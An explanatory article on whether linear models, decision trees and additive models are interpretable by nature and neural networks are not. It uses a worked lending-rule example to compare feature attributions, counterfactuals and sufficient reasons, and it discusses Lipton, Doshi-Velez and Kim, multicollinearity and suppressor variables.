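# Whether some kinds of machine learning model are interpretable by nature, and how much explanation can be demanded of them

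## Models, decisions and kinds of explanation

In machine learning, interpretability is roughly the extent to which a person can understand how a model turns its inputs into an output. Researchers and regulators often describe it as inherent to certain kinds of model. On this view, people can understand a linear model or a decision tree, whereas a neural network is a "black box". The distinction matters outside the field because banks, hospitals and courts use models in decisions about people, and some laws entitle those people to reasons.

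### Training and what comes out of it

Most of these models come from supervised learning. A developer collects past cases with known outcomes, say earlier borrowers and whether each of them repaid, and describes every case by the same list of *features*, such as income or the age of an account. The developer also picks a general form for the rule that is to lead from features to outcome. A training procedure then fills in the numbers that this form leaves open, the *parameters*, so that the rule's outputs match the known outcomes as closely as possible. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the task as a search through a set F of candidate functions for the function f with the smallest average loss,

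(1/n) · Σ Loss(f, zᵢ),

where z₁ to zₙ are the training cases and the loss measures how far off f is on each of them. (They then add a penalty or a constraint that favours functions people can understand.) The set F is the *model class*: all the models of one form. The f at the end of the search is a *fitted model*, one particular member of the class with its parameters fixed.

Take an imaginary lender who looks at four yes-or-no features. Write a = 1 for an applicant with a steady income, b = 1 for one with no missed payments, c = 1 for an account older than five years and d = 1 for home ownership, with 0 for "no" in each case. The lender approves a loan if

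3a + 2b + 2c + 1d ≥ 4.

The model class here contains every rule that multiplies the four features by weights, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights 3, 2, 2 and 1 and the threshold 4 define one fitted model. Suppose an applicant has missed no payments and owns a home, but has no steady income and opened the account only two years ago, which is (0, 1, 0, 1) in the notation above. The score is 2 + 1 = 3, below the threshold, so the lender refuses. A competitor that gave every feature a weight of 1 and set the threshold at 2 would be using a model of the same class, but would lend to this applicant.

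The example is small but realistic. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a scoring system for sleep apnoea in which a doctor adds 4 points if the patient is 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and 2 more if it reaches 40, and subtracts 6 if the patient is female. The doctor sends anyone with more than 1 point for a test. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) presents a five-predictor lending scorecard trained on a public dataset of borrowers. The share of revolving credit in use has a weight of 10, having eight or more open loans and credit lines adds 1 point, and a total of 10 flags the borrower as high-risk.

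### Five classes of model

A *linear model* adds up weighted inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. When used as a classifier, it compares the sum with a threshold, as the lender does. Logistic regression, which *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) calls the credit industry's preferred technique, is also a linear model. It converts the weighted sum into a probability, and the user sets the cut-off.

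A *decision tree* is a branching series of tests. Each branching point tests one feature, and each branch leads to another test or to an end point (a leaf), which holds the output. One can draw the lender's rule as a tree with seven leaves. The first test is for steady income. An applicant who fails it can still get the loan, but only with both a clean payment record and an old account. Trees trained for the same task can differ in size and accuracy. Rudin and colleagues report that on a standard dataset called Monk 2, the long-established training procedure CART grew a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.44% of the test cases correctly. A newer procedure, GOSDT, which optimises the balance between accuracy and size, found a tree with 9 leaves that classified 73.15% correctly.

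An *additive model*, or generalized additive model (GAM), replaces each fixed weight in a linear model with a curve: f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ), plus a constant. A linear model has to add the same amount for every extra year of age, whereas an additive model can let the risk fall until forty and rise afterwards. A reader can plot the curve for age by itself. Every linear model is an additive model whose curves are straight lines.

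An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several smaller models by voting or adding. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, define it as a set of k base models with a majority or weighted vote. Random forests and boosted trees, both built from many decision trees, are the usual examples. One can trace a single tree's decision from the first test to the leaf, but hundreds of trees voting together have no single path, and practitioners often treat the result as a black box. The boundary between ensembles and the other classes is not sharp. If every tree in a boosted ensemble tests just one feature, the sum of the trees is something like an additive model.

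A *neural network* passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function, commonly max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero. A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, nobody can follow the exact mapping from input to output. But a network can be small. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define the perceptron, their version of a linear classifier, as a neural network with no intermediate layers. By that definition, the lender's rule is a neural network.

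### Transparency, and explanation after the fact

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes two things people may want when they ask for an interpretable model. One is *transparency*, which means that a person can follow how the model works. The other is a *post hoc explanation*, an account of the model's output that someone produces after training and that need not describe how the model works. LIME, a well-known post hoc method from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), approximates any classifier near one input with a simple model and offers that simple model as the explanation. A post hoc explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the output. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field, warn that post hoc explanations may not be faithful.

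Explanations also differ in scope. A *global explanation* covers a model's behaviour over all inputs, while a *local explanation* covers only one output. The lender's inequality is global because it gives the decision for all sixteen possible applicants, nine of whom get the loan. The applicant with 3 points probably wants a local explanation.

A transparent model needs no further explanation of how it works, but its individual decisions may still need explaining. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", and Rudin and colleagues hold that sparse trees and sparse linear models do not need post hoc methods, since anyone can see which variables they use and how. But an applicant who asks "why?" usually wants only part of this information, and the inequality does not determine which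 part. Three kinds of local explanation select that part in different ways.

### One refusal, several answers

A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number, its share in the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that every additive method of this sort requires a reference point, an input or a group of inputs with which to compare the case at hand. For a linear model whose features vary independently of one another, Lundberg and Lee give a short formula: the share of feature i is

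wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ),

its weight times its distance from the average. (The formula is a special case of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a feature's contribution over every order in which one could reveal the features.) The shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. For the applicant with 3 points they come out as follows under three different references.

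| Reference | Steady income | No missed payments | Old account | Home ownership | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with none of the four features (score 0) | 0 | +2 | 0 | +1 | +3 |
| A pool in which half have each feature (average score 4) | −1.5 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| A pool in which 10% have a steady income, 90% an old account and half each of the other two (average score 3.6) | −0.3 | +1 | −1.8 | +0.5 | −0.6 |

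The arithmetic is correct in every row. The first row is the lender's own sum, and nothing in it counts against the applicant. The main reason for the low score is the missing income in the second row and the young account in the third.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same shift in simulated credit-bureau records, using an ensemble of trees as the model. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue debt) and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. In a comparison with a broad sample of applicants who had only just passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap in score. Sudjianto and Burakov then compared the applicant with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more similar, and who used 27% of their credit on average. This time credit use contributed most,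 although the applicant's record and the model were the same. So a lender with a duty to state the main reasons for a refusal must choose a comparison group, and that choice can change the reasons.

A *counterfactual explanation* states a change to the input that would have changed the output, with all other variables held fixed. Ideally the change is as small as possible. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who is told that a bank denied them a loan because their annual income was £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough. They recommend such explanations for complicated models because they require no account of how the model works internally, but they work just as well for simple ones. With a steady income the applicant would have scored 6, and with an account older than five years, 5.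 Either change would have secured the loan, and they are equally small if measured by the number of features altered. Wachter and colleagues accept that there may be several counterfactuals, and suggest that their relevance depends on factors such as whether the person can change the feature at all. Here the applicant can look for a steady job or wait three years until the account is old enough.

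A *sufficient reason* is a set of an input's feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are. The whole record is always a sufficient reason for its own result, as Barceló and colleagues note, so the interesting ones are small. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) define sufficient reasons to include only sets from which nothing can be dropped. The refused applicant has exactly one such set: no steady income, and no account older than five years. With those two facts fixed, the remaining features can contribute at most 2 + 1 = 3 points, so the lender refuses regardless. Neither fact is enough alone, since an applicant could make up for either one with the other three features. Other decisions have several minimal sufficient reasons. Someone with all four features scores 8, and four different pairs would each have been enough for approval: steady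 income with any one of the other three, or a clean payment record with an old account.

"Why was I refused?" therefore has more than one true answer, even though the model fits on a single line. The lender can reply that the points came to 3 and the threshold is 4, that either a steady income or an older account would have been enough, or that without either of these nothing else in the file could have helped. The last two replies name the same pair of features, but the counterfactuals describe what one change would do, while the sufficient reason rules out any effect from changes elsewhere. The counterfactuals are most useful to a person who plans to apply again. Someone who suspects that the bank recorded a payment wrongly needs the sum of the points, because the other two replies do not mention payments. Barceló and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary journal that uses a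 machine to reject papers. They also give the statistical answer that the journal accepts only one in twenty of the papers that cite nothing it has published. The lender could likewise say that two of the eight possible applicants without a steady income get the loan.

### The common claim

People still rank whole classes of model by how well a person can understand them. Mumuni and Mumuni count rule sets, decision trees and linear models as the most interpretable families and deep neural networks as opaque. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends logistic regression, rules and simple trees as the first choice for high-stakes clinical work because people can inspect their prediction logic directly. The ICO's *Annexe 2*, a table of algorithm types from the British data protection regulator, rates the interpretability of linear regression as "High".

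The rankings do not quite agree. Bassan and colleagues say that people often treat tree ensembles as black boxes, while *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) puts them among the interpretable models and reserves "barely interpretable" for deep learning. The physics paper also notes that Newton's law and a dense neural network both become trivial if all their parameters are zero, which complicates any ranking of models by class.

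The claim that simple models are interpretable and neural networks are not raises two questions. The first is whether it is true of whole classes of model, so that knowing a model is linear, or a tree, is enough to know that people can understand it, or only of some fitted models and some kinds of explanation. The second is how much explanation someone refused a loan may fairly demand, whether the refusal came from a points table, a neural network or a loan officer.

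## What "interpretable" means, and whether it can belong to a class of models

Whether a whole class of models is interpretable depends on what "interpretable" means, and researchers used the word for years without agreeing on a definition. Lipton complained in 2016, and again in a 2018 revision of the paper, that many authors declared their models interpretable without giving an argument. Lipton's analysis begins with why people want interpretability.

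### What accuracy leaves out

Developers usually score a model using only its predictions and the true outcomes. When people also ask for an interpretation, Lipton infers that the score leaves out something they care about, often because nobody knows how to write it as a formula. For example, an employer may want hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but no obvious function measures ethics or legality.

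Lipton finds five such aims in the literature. Many authors name trust. If trust means confidence that a model is accurate, a good test score should be enough. But it can also mean a willingness to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Relying on a model adds no mistakes if it errs only where people also err. Another aim, causality, is to find causes among the associations that a model has learned, such as the one between thalidomide and birth defects.

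Transferability is the hope that a model will still work when conditions change. Lipton cites a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk. Credit scores have a related weakness. The scoring company FICO uses logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason, but borrowers can improve one of the inputs, their debt ratio, by asking for higher credit limits and keeping their spending the same.

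The two remaining aims are informativeness and fair decisions. Lipton notes that a doctoral student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper learns little from the name of a conference alone, even if the advice is sound. An accuracy score gives little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race. People should also be able to contest a decision, and Lipton argues that this requires an explanation that makes falsifiable claims and a way to change the decision if those claims are false.

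One property is unlikely to serve all five aims. A refused applicant can check every term of the imaginary lender's rule, 3a + 2b + 2c + 1d ≥ 4, but the rule cannot show whether a steady job makes people repay their loans or merely tends to go with repayment.

### Three kinds of transparency, and a rival

Lipton divides transparency into three properties. One of them, *simulatability*, means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through the model's whole calculation in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude. A large model may still need little work for each prediction. A tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no tests can have over a million leaves, too many for a person to survey, but each prediction takes only twenty tests, which a person could follow.

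*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and step has a meaning a person can state. A branch of a tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model might stand for the strength of the association between a feature and the outcome. Lipton advises caution in reading weights this way, because the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can change sign when the developer adds a feature for old age. *Algorithmic transparency* means that people understand how the training procedure behaves, for example if they can prove that it reaches a unique solution.

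Post hoc explanation is a separate notion, which Lipton treats as a competitor to transparency. It can be words, a picture or a comparison with past cases, as when a system supports a diagnosis by showing similar tumours. A decision-maker can offer such an explanation without being transparent. Lipton gives the example of humans, who justify their decisions in words although nobody can follow the workings of their brains.

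### Linear models against deep networks

The popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks gets a different verdict under each of these notions.

Linear models are more interpretable than deep networks in the sense of algorithmic transparency. Developers know the shape of a linear model's error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data they have not yet seen, provided that no feature duplicates another. If two features always agree, training can split the weight between them in any proportion without changing a prediction. Lipton says that the training procedures for deep networks are powerful, but that no one can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

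Not every simple model has this advantage. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical procedures for growing decision trees as suboptimal, because they choose each test greedily, one at a time. Algorithmic transparency also does little to help someone refused a loan, because a proof that training had only one possible result does not explain the refusal.

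The claim fails for simulatability once there are enough features. A linear model with 5,000 features needs about 10,000 multiplications and additions for one prediction, which would take a person about fourteen hours at five seconds each. A neural network with four inputs, one layer of three units and a single output needs about thirty operations, which the same person could finish in under three minutes. Lipton concludes that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", since large ones can be less transparent than a compact network.

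Decomposability can also fail because the features themselves are hard to interpret. Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed data, so a reader can at least understand their inputs. To compete with them, a linear model often needs features that specialists have engineered by hand. Lipton and two co-authors found that, on clinical records, linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) only by giving up decomposability. A weight of 0.7 on "steady income" is easy to interpret, but the same weight on the logarithm of a ratio of two smoothed averages is hard to interpret, even though the model is just as linear.

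If interpretability means post hoc explanation, neural networks may be more interpretable than linear models, because they learn internal representations of their inputs. Researchers can visualise these representations or use them to find the past cases most similar to a new one. Lipton acknowledges that linear models have a better record in studying the natural world, but sees no theoretical reason why that must remain so.

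The verdicts differ because the notions depend on different things. Algorithmic transparency depends on the model class and its training procedure, so it can be a property of a class. Simulatability depends on the size of the fitted model and on the person doing the calculations. Decomposability depends heavily on the features, and calling a model linear does not restrict which features the developer chooses.

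### What a claim about classes could mean

Taken literally, the claim is that every linear model is more interpretable than every neural network. The model with 5,000 features and the network with three units refute this, at least for simulatability. The claim also fails logically, because the lender's rule is both a linear model and, by the definition of Barceló and colleagues, a neural network, so it would have to be more interpretable than itself.

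A more careful version of the claim is that a linear model is easier to understand than a network of the same size. The 5,000-feature example does not count against this, because its two models differ enormously in size. There is also good reason to believe the claim, because the effect of one feature in a network can depend on the others. In the lender's rule, a steady income adds 3 points whatever the other answers are. But a network unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) adds 1 for a steady income only if the applicant has also missed no payments. A reader has to keep track of such combinations, and their number grows quickly.

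Engineered features defeat this version unless both models must use the same inputs. "The same size" is also hard to define across classes. Guidotti and colleagues measure the complexity of a linear model by its non-zero weights, and that of a tree by its depth, nodes and leaves, but a model with ten weights is not obviously the same size as a tree with ten leaves. The comparison is safest within one class. Few would dispute that a linear model with ten weights is easier to follow than one with a thousand on the same inputs.

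One could instead compare models of equal accuracy rather than equal size. Practitioners often need this comparison, since they want to know what they would give up by choosing the simple model. Here the clinical example is a real counterexample, because the linear models came close to the networks only with features that were hard to interpret. Trees can have a similar problem. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) discuss *distillation*, in which a developer trains a tree to copy a network's outputs. In principle the copy can be arbitrarily accurate, but for useful networks the tree tends to become very large, and pruning it makes the copy less accurate. So at equal accuracy the simple class keeps its advantage only on tasks where a small model predicts about as well as a large one.

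The claim could also be about worst cases. Barceló and colleagues rate a class by the computational complexity of answering questions about its models, such as what is the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision. Complexity here means how the work grows with the size of the model in the hardest cases. Under standard assumptions, most of the questions they study are strictly less complex for linear classifiers than for networks with intermediate layers. The earlier examples of a small, easy network and a huge linear model don't contradict this result, because it concerns growth rates in the hardest cases rather than the difficulty of individual models.

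The worst-case version is therefore the most robust of the three, but it covers less than people usually mean by interpretability. An algorithm can search for the smallest change without regard to what the features stand for, so the result does not reflect whether the features are engineered. Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the right notion of interpretability. A human reader also has a fixed capacity, so a favourable rate of growth helps little when the model has 5,000 weights. A class can guarantee interpretability to people only if its definition limits size. "Linear models with at most ten weights, on features the reader knows" is such a class, but the limit on weights and the requirement of familiar features have nothing to do with linearity.

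### Tests on people

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if someone can explain or present it in terms people understand. They write that researchers had mostly relied on "you'll know it when you see it". A typical paper would call a class of models interpretable and then present a method to find the best model in it. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask whether all the models in such classes are equally interpretable, and how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical example cases). They propose to settle such questions by experiment.

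Like Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the demand for interpretability to something missing from the formal problem, which they call *incompleteness*. This is different from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the error in an estimate of a missile's position, but nobody can list in advance every way a credit model might discriminate. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanation where nothing important is missing. Systems that sort letters by postal code or prevent aircraft collisions do without it, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied and tested the system enough to trust it.

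Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. The most demanding tests real people on the real task, for example whether doctors diagnose better with the explanation than without it. An important baseline is how much an explanation written by a human helps. A less demanding level tests lay people on a simplified task. The least demanding uses no people, only a proxy such as the depth of a tree. They consider a proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models. Researchers skip that step if they just call trees interpretable and then shrink them.

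For the simplified tasks they suggest three tests, all of which would work with the lender's rule. In *forward simulation*, a participant sees the points table and the applicant with a clean payment record and a home, and predicts the model's decision. In *counterfactual simulation*, the participant is also told that the model refused the applicant, and names a change that would reverse the decision. In a *forced choice*, the participant picks the better of two explanations. The forced choice is the weakest evidence of understanding, since people may well prefer an explanation that is plausible and false. Lipton raises the same worry about research that avoids the question of correctness by asking people what they like. Answers in the two simulation tests can be checked against the model.

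Doshi-Velez and Kim would eventually like a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and people's measured performance in the cells. One cell might record how well a decision tree of depth less than 4 helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under thirty. They concede that filling the table would be expensive. They expect the results to depend on how much time people have, how expert they are, and the number and kind of units of information in the explanation. A specialist may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms known facts to a smaller, more opaque one.

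On this approach, "linear models are interpretable" is a generalisation over many combinations of task and reader. It might hold for most tasks and most readers, but nobody can establish it by looking at a linear model's formula.

### Explainable, but hard to understand

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that size and complexity do not make a model less explainable. They start from the philosophy of science, where an explanation consists of the fact in question, the statements that account for it, and a link between the two. They consider four well-known accounts of this link. In a *deductive-nomological* explanation, the fact follows logically from true statements that include at least one law. For example, a steel ball rolled across the table because someone brought a magnet near it and magnetic fields attract ferrous metals. An *inductive-statistical* explanation uses a statistical law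 that makes the fact probable. A *causal-mechanical* explanation cites the causal processes and interactions that led to the fact, and a *new mechanist* explanation describes the parts and activities that regularly produce it.

The first premise is that the right kind of link is enough to make something an explanation, even if it is long, inelegant or unsatisfying. The second is that added complexity leaves the link intact. If a fact follows from one law, it also follows from ten laws that are more detailed and together entail the first, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. In the statistical case, extra information may change the probability of the outcome, which can make the explanation worse, but the kind of inference stays the same.

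The third premise is that neural networks fit these accounts. Erasmus and colleagues use the example of an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density and that, in clinical use, agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time. They argue that one can explain why it classified an image as dense by listing the numbers that encode the image, all the network's weights and connections, and the rule that it outputs the most probable class, since the classification follows from these by arithmetic. They conclude that networks of any size are explainable, and that there is no trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

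The third premise is debatable, since the weights of one particular network may not amount to anything like a law. But the main objection is to the first. Nobody can take in a list of millions of weights, and an explanation that no one can grasp seems useless. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) defends a *pragmatic* theory of this sort, on which a correct answer is not necessarily a good explanation and the listener's understanding also matters. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) also centres on understanding. Erasmus and colleagues describe this position as holding that traditional explanations of opaque systems are impossible, but that people can understand such systems by other means.

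Erasmus and colleagues reply that the objection confuses explanation with understanding. Many philosophers hold that understanding something requires having an explanation of it and also meeting some further condition that depends on the person, such as grasping the explanation. This makes explanation necessary for understanding, but it doesn't imply that an explanation must be understood to count as one. An engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not, but the explanation is the same for both.

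The reply is logically sound, but it doesn't resolve the practical complaint. Erasmus and colleagues in effect accept the complaint but treat it as one about *interpretation*, which they define as something one does to an explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. One can restrict the explanation to a single case, approximate it, or restate it in a more familiar form. They offer this definition despite Krishnan's argument that the search for such definitions is misguided. Zerilli (2022) likewise defines interpretability as a property of explanations, not of systems.

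If every model is explainable in this sense, the word can no longer be used to distinguish linear models from networks, and any difference between them has to lie in how well people understand the explanations. Erasmus and colleagues observe that a person can understand an explanation in one form but not in an equivalent one, just as they can understand an English sentence but not its translation. The lender could publish its rule as an inequality, a tree with seven leaves or a table with sixteen rows. All three give the same decision for every applicant, but a reader who understands one quickly may be slow with another.

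### Interpretable to whom?

Several recent papers write the reader into the definition. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a function m interpretable for a user if

h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every input x,

where τ translates the model's symbols into the user's terms and h is the user's own way of reaching a conclusion. One can run the model and translate its output, or translate the input and work out the answer oneself, and the two routes must agree. For the lender's rule, a user can check all sixteen cases. With a hundred yes-or-no features there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, so nobody can verify the condition by going through the list. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* draws the consequence that any function is interpretable in principle, but only relative to a user, and that interpretability comes in degrees, because the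 two routes may agree on some inputs and not on others. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) uses a similar test: can the user build a mental model whose predictions match the translated outputs?

The equation doesn't limit how hard the user has to work. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit by giving the user a fixed vocabulary and bounded computing power. To be interpretable for that user, a model must meet three requirements. First, the model and user must agree on what each concept means. Second, the concepts must determine the output, so changing the background of a photograph makes no difference once the model has registered "small" and "round". Third, the model may combine concepts only in ways the user can reason about. A rule that joins a thousand conditions with "and" fails the third requirement,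 even if each condition is clear. Training then becomes a search for the most accurate model that is interpretable for the given user, a formulation for which the paper cites Rudin.

None of the three conditions mentions a model class, and a neural network can satisfy them if its designer builds them in. Barbiero and colleagues report language models of this kind that match equivalent opaque ones, and they call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design. That is strong evidence against the idea that networks are opaque by nature. But it applies to the definition's idealised user, and experiments of the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim describe would be needed to show whether a patient or a loan applicant could follow such a model. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) also reports an argument by Zhou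 and Danks that interpretability is not intrinsic to a model, because engineers, users and the people affected by its decisions have different goals.

Other recent work still ranks model classes by interpretability. Guidotti and colleagues write that black-box behaviour is often inherent to the function space (the model class), and they call decision trees inherently interpretable. But they also hold that limiting a tree's depth makes it more interpretable, and they require the features to make sense to people. Their general claim is therefore subject to the same limits on size and inputs that Lipton uses in his counterexamples.

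The physics review *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* ties interpretability mainly to a model's form. On this view, Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant. That is convincing for a law with one parameter, but less so for a linear model with 5,000 weights, which becomes easy to follow if training sets all but ten of them to zero. The review calls its ranking subjective and describes interpretability as a deliberate modelling choice, not an inherent property. It ranks proprietary models that users cannot inspect at the bottom of its scale. By that standard, the lender's rule would drop from the top of the scale to the bottom if the bank kept the weights secret.

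The March 2026 survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* finds that the field still has no formal definition of interpretability. Its examples of interpretable models are "sparse" linear models and "shallow" decision trees, and much of that claim depends on the models being sparse or shallow. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks why linear models and trees count as highly interpretable, and finds that people gain interpretability from different models in different ways, but that one can state clearly what it consists of in each case.

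## What can be read off linear models, decision trees and additive models

A reader can see the weights in a linear model, the path from the first test to a leaf in a decision tree, and the curves in an additive model. These correctly describe the fitted model's calculation. But readers usually want to know more, such as which facts were enough to decide a case, or which features matter in the part of the world the data came from. Weights, paths and curves are much less reliable for answering those questions.

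### Weights on correlated features

A weight looks like an explanation because a linear model treats every feature separately. In the lender's rule, a steady income adds 3 points regardless of the applicant's other features. If the developer first rescales all the features to the same average and spread, the sizes of the weights can also be compared, and it is natural to assume that the largest weight belongs to the most important feature.

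Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, set two conditions for reading weights in this way. Training on another sample from the same source should give roughly the same weights, and features that measure nearly the same thing should get weights of the same sign and similar size. Both can fail when features are strongly correlated with one another, which statisticians call *multicollinearity*.

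The first failure follows from a short calculation. With a single rescaled feature and N training cases, the variance of the fitted weight from sample to sample is σ²/N, where σ² is the variance in the outcome that the inputs leave unexplained. With several features, a weight stands for the effect of one feature while the others stay fixed, so training can learn it only from the part of that feature that the others do not predict. If the other features predict a share R² of its variance, only 1 − R² is left to learn from, and the variance of the weight becomes

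(σ²/N) · 1/(1 − R²).

The second factor is the *variance inflation factor*. At R² = 0.99 it is 100, so the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is ten times as large as it would be for an uncorrelated feature. The developer would need a hundred times as many cases to bring it back down to that level. By a common rule of thumb, a factor above 10, which corresponds to an R² above 0.9, is severe. The formula treats the inputs as fixed, and Sharma and colleagues point out that variation in the inputs can only add to the total.

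They tested linear models on two physics datasets. One describes 21,263 superconducting materials by 81 features, and the task is to predict the temperature below which each material loses its electrical resistance. Eighty of the features summarize the material's chemical elements, using ten statistics, such as the mean, geometric mean and range, for each of eight properties, such as atomic mass. The last feature is the number of elements. The other dataset describes 40,000 particles in a simulated glass-forming liquid by 60 features, which are six physical quantities averaged over ten distances. The task is to predict how far each particle will move.

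With ten training cases per feature, the weights varied between resampled training sets by about as much as their average size, and sometimes more. With 200 cases per feature, this variation shrank, as the formula predicts. The models also predicted well, accounting for about 74% of the variance on new data in both datasets, almost as much as in training. But the weights of similar features still differed in sign. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass had weights of opposite sign, though they carry nearly the same information and both correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction. The weighted mean of the atomic radius had one of the largest weights in the model and an inflation factor of around 10,000. Inflation factors in the glass data went even higher.

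More data cannot cure the opposite signs, because they do not come from sampling error. Suppose two rescaled features have a correlation of r = 0.99 with each other, and correlations of r₁ = 0.60 and r₂ = 0.55 with the outcome. The weights with the smallest squared error are

w₁ = (r₁ − r·r₂)/(1 − r²) and w₂ = (r₂ − r·r₁)/(1 − r²),

which come to 2.79 and −2.21. The second feature rises with the outcome but has a large negative weight. This happens because the small difference between the two features carries some information about the outcome, and the model has to multiply that difference by a large number to use it. The weight of −2.21 correctly gives the change in the prediction if the second feature rises by one unit while the first stays fixed. In the data, however, the two features hardly ever move apart like that.

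Accuracy does little to determine the weights either. Weights of 1.79 and −1.21 would lower the share of variance explained only from 46% to 44%. Sharma and colleagues borrow the term "soft modes" from physics for directions in which the weights can move a long way with almost no loss of accuracy.

A standard remedy is *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty of α/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the training error. This discourages large weights that nearly cancel. In both physics datasets, setting α = 0.1 removed most of the changes in sign and much of the variation between samples, while the predictions stayed good. Sharma and colleagues also prove that under ridge regression the inflation factor cannot exceed 1/(4α), so α = 0.025 is enough to keep it within the rule of thumb.

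But the weights depend on the value chosen for α. In the two-feature example they are 1.54 and −0.96 at α = 0.01, and 0.50 and 0.05 at α = 0.1, so the second weight changes sign. Sharma and colleagues warn that the pattern of weights can change drastically even when the predictions barely do, and they see no fundamental reason to prefer one value of α for interpretation. They put more hope in using fewer features, though they leave open how best to select them. Even then, if a developer keeps the mean atomic mass and drops the geometric mean, the remaining weight reflects both, and a reader who sees only the finished model cannot know that.

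None of this makes a linear model harder to apply. A lender whose rule had weights of 2.79 and −2.21 on two near-identical measures of savings could still show an applicant exactly how the total was calculated. But the applicant would be wrong to conclude from the negative weight that higher savings on the second measure make people less likely to repay.

### Suppressor variables

A feature can have a large weight even if it is unrelated to the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a minimal example. A developer wants to recover a signal s, but can measure only x₁ = s + d, where d is a disturbance, and x₂ = d. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s perfectly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two features look equally important, although x₂ by itself contains no information about s. A feature that the model uses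 only to cancel noise in another feature, as it uses x₂ here, is called a *suppressor variable*.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe how this could happen in medicine. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can predict the disease better by correcting for age, which requires a weight on age. A doctor who reads the weights might wrongly conclude that the disease is more common, or less common, among older people.

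The weight can even exceed that of the informative feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a problem in which the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. In the best possible classifier, the suppressor's weight is

−c · s₁/s₂

times the weight of the informative feature, where c is the correlation of the noise, and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations in the informative feature and the suppressor. With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in the informative feature, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the other. Keeping only the features with the largest weights is therefore no protection.

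Most post hoc methods have the same fault. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the output of about a dozen of them on this problem. LIME, counterfactual explanations and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's method based on the Shapley value) all give the suppressor some importance, as does permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values reduces a model's accuracy.

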